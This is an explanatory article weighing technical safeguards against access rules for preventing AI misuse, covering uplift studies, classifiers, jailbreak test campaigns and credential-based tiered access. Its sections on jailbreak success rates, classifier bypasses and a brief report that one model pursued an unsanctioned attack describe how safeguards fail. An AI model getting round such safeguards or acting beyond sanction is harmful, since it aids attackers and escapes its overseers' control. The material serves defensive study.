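# Technical Safeguards or Access Rules: Which Better Prevents AI Misuse?

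## What are the two approaches to preventing AI misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as automating scam emails or asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. There are two broad approaches to preventing it. One is to build technical safeguards into or around the model, so that it declines to help or a filter blocks the answer. The other is to write rules about who may use or release a model and who pays for any damage. Most large AI companies do some of each, but staff, money and political attention are limited, and people disagree about which approach should get more of them.

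### Why misuse survives a well-behaved model

In AI misuse, the user supplies the harmful aim and the system may follow instructions faithfully throughout, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Much AI safety research concerns a different danger, misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) explained that the usual way to distinguish the cases is to ask who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI did, and in an accident nobody in power did. She doubted that these labels help much with realistic scenarios, such as one where AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of resources they neither own nor care about. The labels work well enough for scams, cyberattacks and weapons.

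Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment can even make misuse easier. They use "aligned" in a narrow technical sense, for a system that tries to do what its designers or users want. Such a system gives no weight to anyone else, so the people it serves can turn it against others. A badly aligned system is a poor tool for this because it can't be relied on to carry out a plan with many steps. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive work, though they think a milder version might hold for current systems.

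They acknowledge that this problem can be avoided in principle if A includes everyone whose interests count morally, since nobody is then left outside A to harm. AI companies attempt something similar when they train models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest, where harmlessness means withholding dangerous output even from a user who wants it. But helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and attackers exploit the conflict. Anyone with enough access to a model can also use these training methods, including people who want a model that obeys them in everything.

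Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He supposes that AI systems do what humans want and that anyone can rent one as capable as a genius. Mass destruction takes both motive and ability. At present, most people able to release a plague are highly trained and have careers to lose, and very few of them want to. A model that could coach an unskilled person through the work would break that link between skill and restraint. He thinks the best objection is that unskilled attackers may lack the patience for a project of several months, or may not be drawn to biological weapons at all. He calls this flimsy protection, since a single motivated attacker would be enough. That seems right, but the size of the danger depends on how many such people exist, and he does not estimate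 the number.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a blog post by agarriga, argues that AI systems are getting steadily better at following their developers' intent, and lists bioterrorism among the problems to take up next. But it also plays down misuse, because language models do not yet help bioterrorists much and attempts to get around safeguards may become easy to detect. Its claim about alignment is doubtful too. In October 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published an examination of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an attack that nobody had sanctioned. Reliable obedience is still an assumption that people make so they can consider misuse separately.

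### Defining the terms

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful is a political question, and consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn.

Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success above what other available tools give. The comparison is the important part. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the baseline at open documents, search engines and ordinary software, so a model that only repeats what a search would have found provides no uplift. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses it as a ratio:

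$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{expected probability of success with AI}}{\text{expected probability of success without AI}}$$

An uplift of 2 could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 20% to 40%, so the ratio is of little use for judging danger without the baseline.

The usual way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Companies base serious decisions on uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework whose danger threshold is "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reviewed existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found samples that were too small, missing control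 groups and methods too different to compare. Results also go out of date. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 that found no significant difference between attack plans from people with internet access alone and plans from people who also had a language model. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success", though this claim is loosely worded and relies on the company's interpretation of its own tests.

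A technical safeguard is a measure in or around a model that stops it from helping users cause harm. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* uses the term for measures developers take to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers can filter dangerous material from the model's training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. They can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. They can also monitor use for suspicious patterns over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine these kinds of measures at several stages so that one failure does less damage, a strategy called defence-in-depth.

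Access governance is the set of rules and institutions that settle who may use or release a capability and who answers for harm. It takes several forms:

- Identity checks, or know-your-customer (KYC) duties, require a provider to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer wants the service for.
- Structured access means offering a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work.
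- Tiered access gives verified users capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else.
- Licensing requires official permission before anyone trains, releases or uses a model.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one has caused or failed to prevent.

The two approaches overlap. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists access control alongside monitoring among the five practices it covers. The approaches also depend on each other. A filter is reliable only while the developer controls the model, since users who have the weights can often switch it off, and a tiered access system needs something like a classifier to detect requests that belong to a restricted tier. The two can still be distinguished by what they assess, since technical safeguards mostly assess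 a request or an answer, while access governance assesses a person or a company.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the misuse chain. First, someone gains the capability to do harm. Second, that person uses it and the harm reaches victims. Third, the culprit and the victims face the consequences. A measure against misuse can act at any of these stages.

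*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of the same work, uses the example of pornographic deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. An AI company can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery, and can decline to release the model openly so that users cannot remove the block. If someone makes the images anyway, social media platforms can identify them and stop them from spreading. Afterwards, the company can cut off the offender's access and the courts can punish the offender.

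The table places the main measures on the chain, along with some that belong to neither approach.

| Stage | Technical safeguards | Access governance | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining the capability | Data filtering, refusal training, classifiers | Identity checks, structured and tiered access, licensing | Screening orders for dangerous materials |
| Using it to do harm | Monitoring that flags suspicious use | Suspending a user's access | Spam filters, software repairs, removal of harmful content |
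| Consequences | Logs that help trace the culprit | Liability, permanent loss of access | Criminal penalties |

Most measures from both approaches are in the top row. Both aim to keep a capability from people who would abuse it, and they may compete with or complement each other. The middle of the chain is largely handled by others, such as platforms, network defenders and public health agencies. The last column also has an entry in the top row because an attacker usually needs more than AI. Researchers once used a drug-discovery model to list more than 40,000 potential toxins, but someone would still have to make one of them to cause harm. Physical steps like this are chokepoints, places outside the model that an attacker has to pass.

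Liability applies after misuse occurs, but much of its effect comes earlier, because a company that expects to pay for misuse of its model has a reason to build safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell point to American credit cards as an example. The law lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security before any fraud takes place.

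Acting early has a price. Measures near the start of the chain tend to be blunt, because at that point nobody knows what the user will do with the output. A ban on all text about violence would stop some threats, and it would also stop a student from analysing a war novel. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and suggest estimating it by multiplying four ratios:

$$\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{effect on misuses}}{\text{effect on uses}}$$

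A true positive is a misuse that the measure catches, and a false positive is a harmless request that it blocks. If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents outweighs the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 90 malicious ones and 9,999 innocent ones. If a blocked user, malicious or innocent, gets nothing they wanted, the filter is worth having only when the average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. A filter for rude limericks would fail that test, while one for help with biological weapons would pass easily. This is why Anderljung and Hazell think early restrictions are most justified where the potential harm is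 severe, later measures are too weak, and the restriction can be narrowly targeted.

### The dual-use dilemma

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A scientist designing a vaccine might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Both could type exactly the same words, so no filter that examines only the words, however sophisticated, can distinguish between them.

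Any policy the provider adopts for such a question will sometimes be wrong. Refusing turns away legitimate researchers, which Wybitul calls over-refusal, while answering helps some attackers, which he calls under-refusal. Systems can use the rest of the conversation to estimate the user's purpose, but an attacker can lie there too. Anderljung and Hazell had noticed the same difficulty in computer security, where a question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from a professional protecting it.

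The dilemma is separate from the better-known problem of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A model that nobody could jailbreak would still need some way to handle the virology question. Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials before answering, which adds information from outside the conversation. This supports access governance, but only for requests in the grey zone, since many others are plainly harmless and some are plainly harmful from their content alone. Credentials also don't reveal intentions. One of Amodei's examples of a skilled attacker is Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001 and would presumably have passed any check on his qualifications.

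### Three claims about where the problem lies

One view is that misuse is mainly an engineering problem. It holds that models give harmful help because safeguards are not yet good enough, and that research will improve them. Public bodies already fund work on this basis. UK AISI warns that the gap between what AI can do and the available mitigations "is growing fast", and has been recruiting research scientists and engineers to close it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the growth of misuse among its reasons for updating a list of research problems. If this view is right, misuse should succeed mostly where safeguards break under attack, and better safeguards should reduce it.

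The rival view is that misuse is mainly an institutional problem. The difficulty is getting companies to use safeguards that already exist, and deciding who should have access to what. Amodei makes some of the case for this view, although he runs a company that builds safeguards. He writes that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and nothing obliges a competitor to spend the same. Each company could save money by dropping its classifiers, and no single company can remove that incentive for the others by keeping its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise conclude that "especially good governance" seems essential, alongside technical work on robustness and control. If this view is right, we would expect misuse where a developer left out a known safeguard, or where the wrong person had access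 and nobody had a duty to check.

Few people support only one approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes society-wide measures as a complement to technical safeguards, and Amodei wants classifiers, legislation and better defences against disease. The two sides disagree about what is holding prevention back now.

A third claim is that the bottleneck is talent, because too few researchers and engineers have the skills to build and test safeguards. This differs from the engineering view, since work on a hard technical problem might lack computing power, or access to the most capable models, while qualified applicants go without jobs. Institutions need technical staff too, because a regulator cannot sensibly require a safeguard it cannot evaluate. Recruitment drives like UK AISI's show demand for such people, but showing that talent is the bottleneck would require evidence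 that funded posts stay empty, or that prevention improves when they are filled.

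## How do technical safeguards work, and how well do they hold?

GovAI's survey of technical safeguards sorts current practice into three levels. At the model level, developers filter a model's training data and then use further training to shape how it responds. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control access. At the governance level, they test the model before release and use the results to help decide whether to release it and how to design its safeguards. The technical layers differ in cost and in how they fail, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

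### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to stop a model from explaining something dangerous is to keep the model from learning it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this capability limitation. Developers either filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove specific knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning.

To filter training data, a developer has to pick out dangerous text from an enormous collection before training starts. If the filter misses something important or removes too much, the developer may have to retrain the model, which is expensive. O'Brien, who worked on a filtering study with researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, reports that even simple filtering seems to prevent a model from acquiring unsafe knowledge, though with limitations and open questions. Filtering is especially appealing for models that anyone can download,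 because most other safeguards leave the knowledge in the weights and try to suppress it.

The main drawback of filtering is that it can make a model less useful, because a paper that would help someone make a virus more dangerous may also contain a lot of ordinary biology. Finer filters reduce this problem by letting a developer remove a dangerous passage and keep the rest of the page. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research from January 2026, reports that filtering individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, works better than discarding whole documents.

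Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from encountering the removed material later. A user can paste it into the conversation, or the model may find it with a search tool. Filtering also seems poorly suited to cybersecurity. A model that is good at writing and fixing code will probably be good at finding flaws in it, and no developer wants to remove programming from the training data.

### Training the model to refuse

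Developers next train the model to decline harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. This adds little to the cost of running it, since the model itself refuses. But the model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak can extract it.

A model that blocks most single attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures.

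That figure accompanies a discussion of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. It is therefore only indirect evidence about users who make harmful requests themselves. More recent numbers for prompt injection vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. In the same tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

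### Classifiers and the safety margin

Since refusal training is unreliable on its own, developers also use classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs. A classifier can stop an answer partway through, and developers can retrain it without changing the main model, so it is easier to fix when someone finds a weakness.

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and also blocks more harmless requests. Where to put it is a case of the misuse-use tradeoff. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm from answering a malicious request, and *V* the value of answering a harmless one. Blocking does more good than answering when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which rearranges to:

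$$p > \frac{V}{V + H}$$

If one missed attack does 999 times as much harm as one useful answer does good, the developer should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious. Among borderline requests at that threshold, the system blocks 999 harmless ones for every malicious one. Users will reasonably see this as a malfunction, but it results from how much more harm a missed attack does than a useful answer does good.

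The trade-off gets worse as the threshold falls. Suppose a million requests include 100 malicious ones. A moderate threshold catches 90 of them and blocks 1,000 harmless requests, or about 11 for each attack it stops. A much lower threshold catches 99 and blocks 10,000 harmless requests. Stopping the nine extra attacks therefore means blocking 9,000 more harmless requests, or 1,000 for each attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *H*, which nobody knows precisely, so choosing a threshold takes a good deal of judgement.

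Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model and went to a small group of trusted partners. The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

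In a follow-up post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
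| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, and treat any block as a false positive |

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches material the company blocked only as a precaution, and would need a stronger jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it stays within the margin, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them.

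Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for, and the US government's response took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic says the bypass was minor. In its own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also produced code to exploit a vulnerability in one case, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity of the flaw was still contested, and that the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks.

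Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the comparison with other models. The demonstration looks minor only because an attacker could have obtained it elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to measure danger, but the safeguard still let through a kind of request it was supposed to stop, since Anthropic's own table puts exploit development among the high-risk uses, outside the margin.

In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the company says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets some help. Anthropic does not say how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

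### Constitutional classifiers under attack

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for this area, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, and the classifiers learn from them. To cover a new threat, the company can change the list and generate new examples. One classifier checks what users type, and another checks what the model writes.

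This worked fairly well, but with noticeable drawbacks. Business Standard reports that in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the system raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The company offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

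Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the system stronger while using less compute. First, they replaced the separate check on the user's request with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, since some answers look innocent on their own. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then added a small classifier in front, which screened every exchange and sent only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal signals as it writes. The model produces these signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

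The team tested each version by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. They counted a single attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An AI grader scored the detail.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused |
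|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen added | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the rebuilt 2025 design costs about as much as the original did, the final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model. Amodei's figure from the same month is higher, close to 5%, perhaps because some of Anthropic's models still used older classifiers. Either way, cost is becoming a weaker reason to leave classifiers out.

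The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table. In a campaign that took an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the final version, after 30 hours of work. But successful attacks are so rare that luck could have affected this result. If the final version were no better than the 2025 design, and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also used different questions, rewards and underlying models. The paper also compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but most of that drop had already happened in the rebuilt version of the old design.

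A jailbreak counted as universal in these tests only if it worked on all eight questions. Testers found four in the rebuilt 2025 design, after 27 hours on average, and one in the version that read request and answer together, after 100 hours. They found none in the final version or the one before it, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the reward programme did break the earlier of these two, with substantial effort and automated tools. A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak therefore mostly establishes a minimum for the skill and time an attacker needs.

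Getting past a classifier can also leave the attacker with a worse model. The team measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using two attacks similar to ones that had beaten the old design. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under the attacks. For someone attempting a long and delicate laboratory procedure, this loss of accuracy could matter as much as a refusal. The team is cautious about relying on this effect, because the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

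### Monitoring after the fact

Some misuse only becomes apparent over time. Forty questions about a pathogen over a month may suggest a project, even if each one could pass for homework. Companies can monitor for such patterns by searching stored conversations, then suspend accounts or improve their classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 report on its stricter deployment safeguards lists offline monitoring, threat intelligence, a rapid response process and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, in addition to classifiers.

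Monitoring requires keeping records of what users did and having staff investigate them, which takes away some privacy. By the time anyone reviews a dangerous answer, the user already has it. Monitoring therefore makes more sense against misuse that takes many steps, such as a long cyberattack, than against a request for one crucial fact. A company also can't see what its users do with a competitor's model.

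There is little direct evidence of how well monitoring works, but a covert government test in 2026 provides some. Investigators spent hours extracting attack plans from four chatbots. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

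### What outsiders found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran that test in spring 2026 on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving a mass-casualty explosion and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk (2026), safeguards on all four responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past them each time and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. The GAO released its report on 18 November and kept the prompts and methods secret.

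The auditors called the resulting plans "largely viable". Experts they consulted confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). However, one plan's date did not match its intended event, and others had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The investigators did not test every instruction.

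Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). It questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. This question of uplift is the most serious objection to the test. The GAO had no comparison group working without AI. It agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring this advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. The test therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much the failure would have helped an attacker.

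OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. The complaint is fair, since the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Rerunning old requests is also an easier test than a real attack, because an attacker would adapt to the new model. Google said the investigators had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since strengthened its safeguards.

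The GAO ran one test per platform, so its results don't show which company does better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, addresses that question. FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It used more than 60 publicly documented techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model.

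| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference. Random search found 63 of the jailbreaks on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini, and expert-guided attacks found the rest. The last two rows are lower bounds because those searches found nothing, so success would have cost more than the search did. FAR.AI also deliberately held back some attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a zero in this table means only that these particular attacks failed.

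These results do not necessarily conflict with the GAO's. The GAO tested earlier versions, and its investigators needed only one plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI sought a reusable method that worked across a field. A model can resist universal jailbreaks and still fail against a person who spends a day on a single objective. The systems that resisted attacks best had classifiers aimed at specific dangers, and making a chatbot equally strict about everything would be far more disruptive.

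FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. This is plausible for the attacks in its toolkit, which all came from public sources. If so, anyone who wants to improve the weakest models could use those defences. But the safeguards on models that resisted the attacks are less useful while weaker models are available, because an attacker can switch to one of those.

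### Scoring a jailbreak

Companies and governments need some way to decide which jailbreaks deserve an urgent response, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that they had no common one. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks shortly afterwards, based on four criteria:

- Capability gain is the jailbreak's uplift, measured against existing tools.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
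- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The draft adds up the four scores to produce a severity level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the final level but can't lower it. If there is no capability gain, scoring stops and the level is 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

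In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale for rating jailbreaks, which closely resembles Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and the combined rating runs from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak that scores a zero can still be harmful, but is handled under a platform's ordinary policies and security practices. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

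Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but those tools include other AI models with weaker safeguards. If one company releases a powerful model that is easy to jailbreak, jailbreaks of its better-protected rivals score as less severe, even though the rivals' safeguards are no stronger than before. A low score is therefore a poor guide to how well a safeguard works. The scorer also has to judge capability gain, which is the hardest part of the rating. People disagreed about it in the Fable 5 case, and a company rating a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in the answer.

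### Who pays for over-blocking

A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users but can still burden a few, because refusals do not fall evenly. At that rate, a million requests produce 500 refusals. Suppose that 1,000 of those requests came from scientists working on dangerous pathogens, and that they received half of the refusals. A quarter of their requests would fail, while almost nobody else would notice. This example is hypothetical, but the concern is real. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, when used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. An average over all traffic can easily hide this, so developers should also report refusal rates for the professions most likely to ask sensitive questions.

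Security professionals face the same problem, but in their case the refusals are intentional. The high-risk category that Fable 5 blocks includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. These professionals can use an older model instead, but a criminal with a jailbreak or a less protected model may then have better tools than they do.

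Clearer rules would help with some of these cases. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current frontier models handle cybersecurity requests inconsistently. It proposes basing refusal decisions on a request's content, under a policy that each organisation can adjust to the risks it will accept. This should make refusals more predictable, and a security firm could choose a looser policy than the operator of a public chatbot. The dual-use dilemma would remain. Anthropic accepts this limit in its account of the high-risk category, where the decision depends on who is doing the work and with what authority. It expects to keep blocking such requests "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

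## How do identity checks and tiered access work, and where do they fail?

A company can reserve a capability for known good actors only while it controls the model. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) explains how a developer can keep that control and still let people use the model. AI software is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, and publishing the file gives away both. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, people can use the tool remotely. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

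Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use a system and for what, and a developer can build them into the software or the sign-up procedure. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining or rebuilding the system to escape those limits.

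Releasing only part of a system is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Researchers at Microsoft built DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, and published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found substitute code online had the full chatbot. A developer also can't recall a published file, and recipients can pass it on. If the model runs on the developer's server instead, the developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous or close one person's account.

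One worry about tiered access is that it gives a few companies a lot of power over everyone else. Shevlane replies that developers could hand access decisions to other bodies, or governments could regulate those decisions. So far the companies have mostly decided for themselves, though government-approved customer lists are an exception.

### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul's answer to the dual-use dilemma builds on this kind of control. The system refuses grey-zone requests by default and opens particular categories of knowledge to people with the right credentials. It works in four steps:

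1. The provider and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into categories by topic and risk.
2. They choose a credential for each category. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can ask about basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier decides whether it belongs to a restricted category.
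4. If it does, the system looks up whether the user holds the credential.

If a user lacks the credential and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and explains which verification would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases, it can let the model write the answer, keep fuller records and review the text before sending it.

Wybitul argues that asking for credentials can't make legitimate users worse off, as long as the company asks only where it would otherwise have refused. Anyone who dislikes the check can skip it and get the same refusal as before. This is right about users, but the effect on safety depends on how many attackers can get a credential, because each one who does will receive answers that the old system withheld.

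The threshold from the discussion of classifiers makes this more exact. Let *p* be the share of people asking a grey-zone question who are malicious. Suppose a check passes a fraction *a* of the legitimate ones and a fraction *b* of the malicious ones. The odds that someone who passed is malicious are:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b}{a}$$

In the earlier case, one missed attack does 999 times as much harm as a useful answer does good, so the provider should refuse anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If one person in 100 is malicious, the provider should refuse everyone who hasn't gone through a check. A check that passes 90% of legitimate users and 5% of malicious ones lowers the chance to about 0.06% for people who pass, so the provider should answer them. If the check instead passes 20% of malicious users, the chance is about 0.22%, and the provider should refuse even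 people with credentials. The break-even point is a check that passes about 9% of malicious users.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a mediocre check may not justify opening the category. Wybitul assumes that providers can make checks strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. For moderate risks, he suggests existing identity services, which cost under $2 per user. These services verify who a user is and leave a record for investigators, but they don't reveal what the user intends to do. For high risks, he would rely on existing certificates in the field, such as government permits to handle dangerous pathogens.

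Checking credentials also doesn't remove the need for classifiers. If the classifier fails to recognise an answer as virology, the system never checks for the certificate. Wybitul considers three ways to enforce the categories. Separate models for each group of users would be the most robust, since the public model would lack the restricted knowledge, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of them. Another option is to confine each field's knowledge to its own module inside one model and check the user's credentials whenever that module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off would also lose the knowledge in it, but nobody had tested this approach when Wybitul proposed it. The practical option is an ordinary classifier like Anthropic's, but testers keep finding weaknesses in such classifiers.

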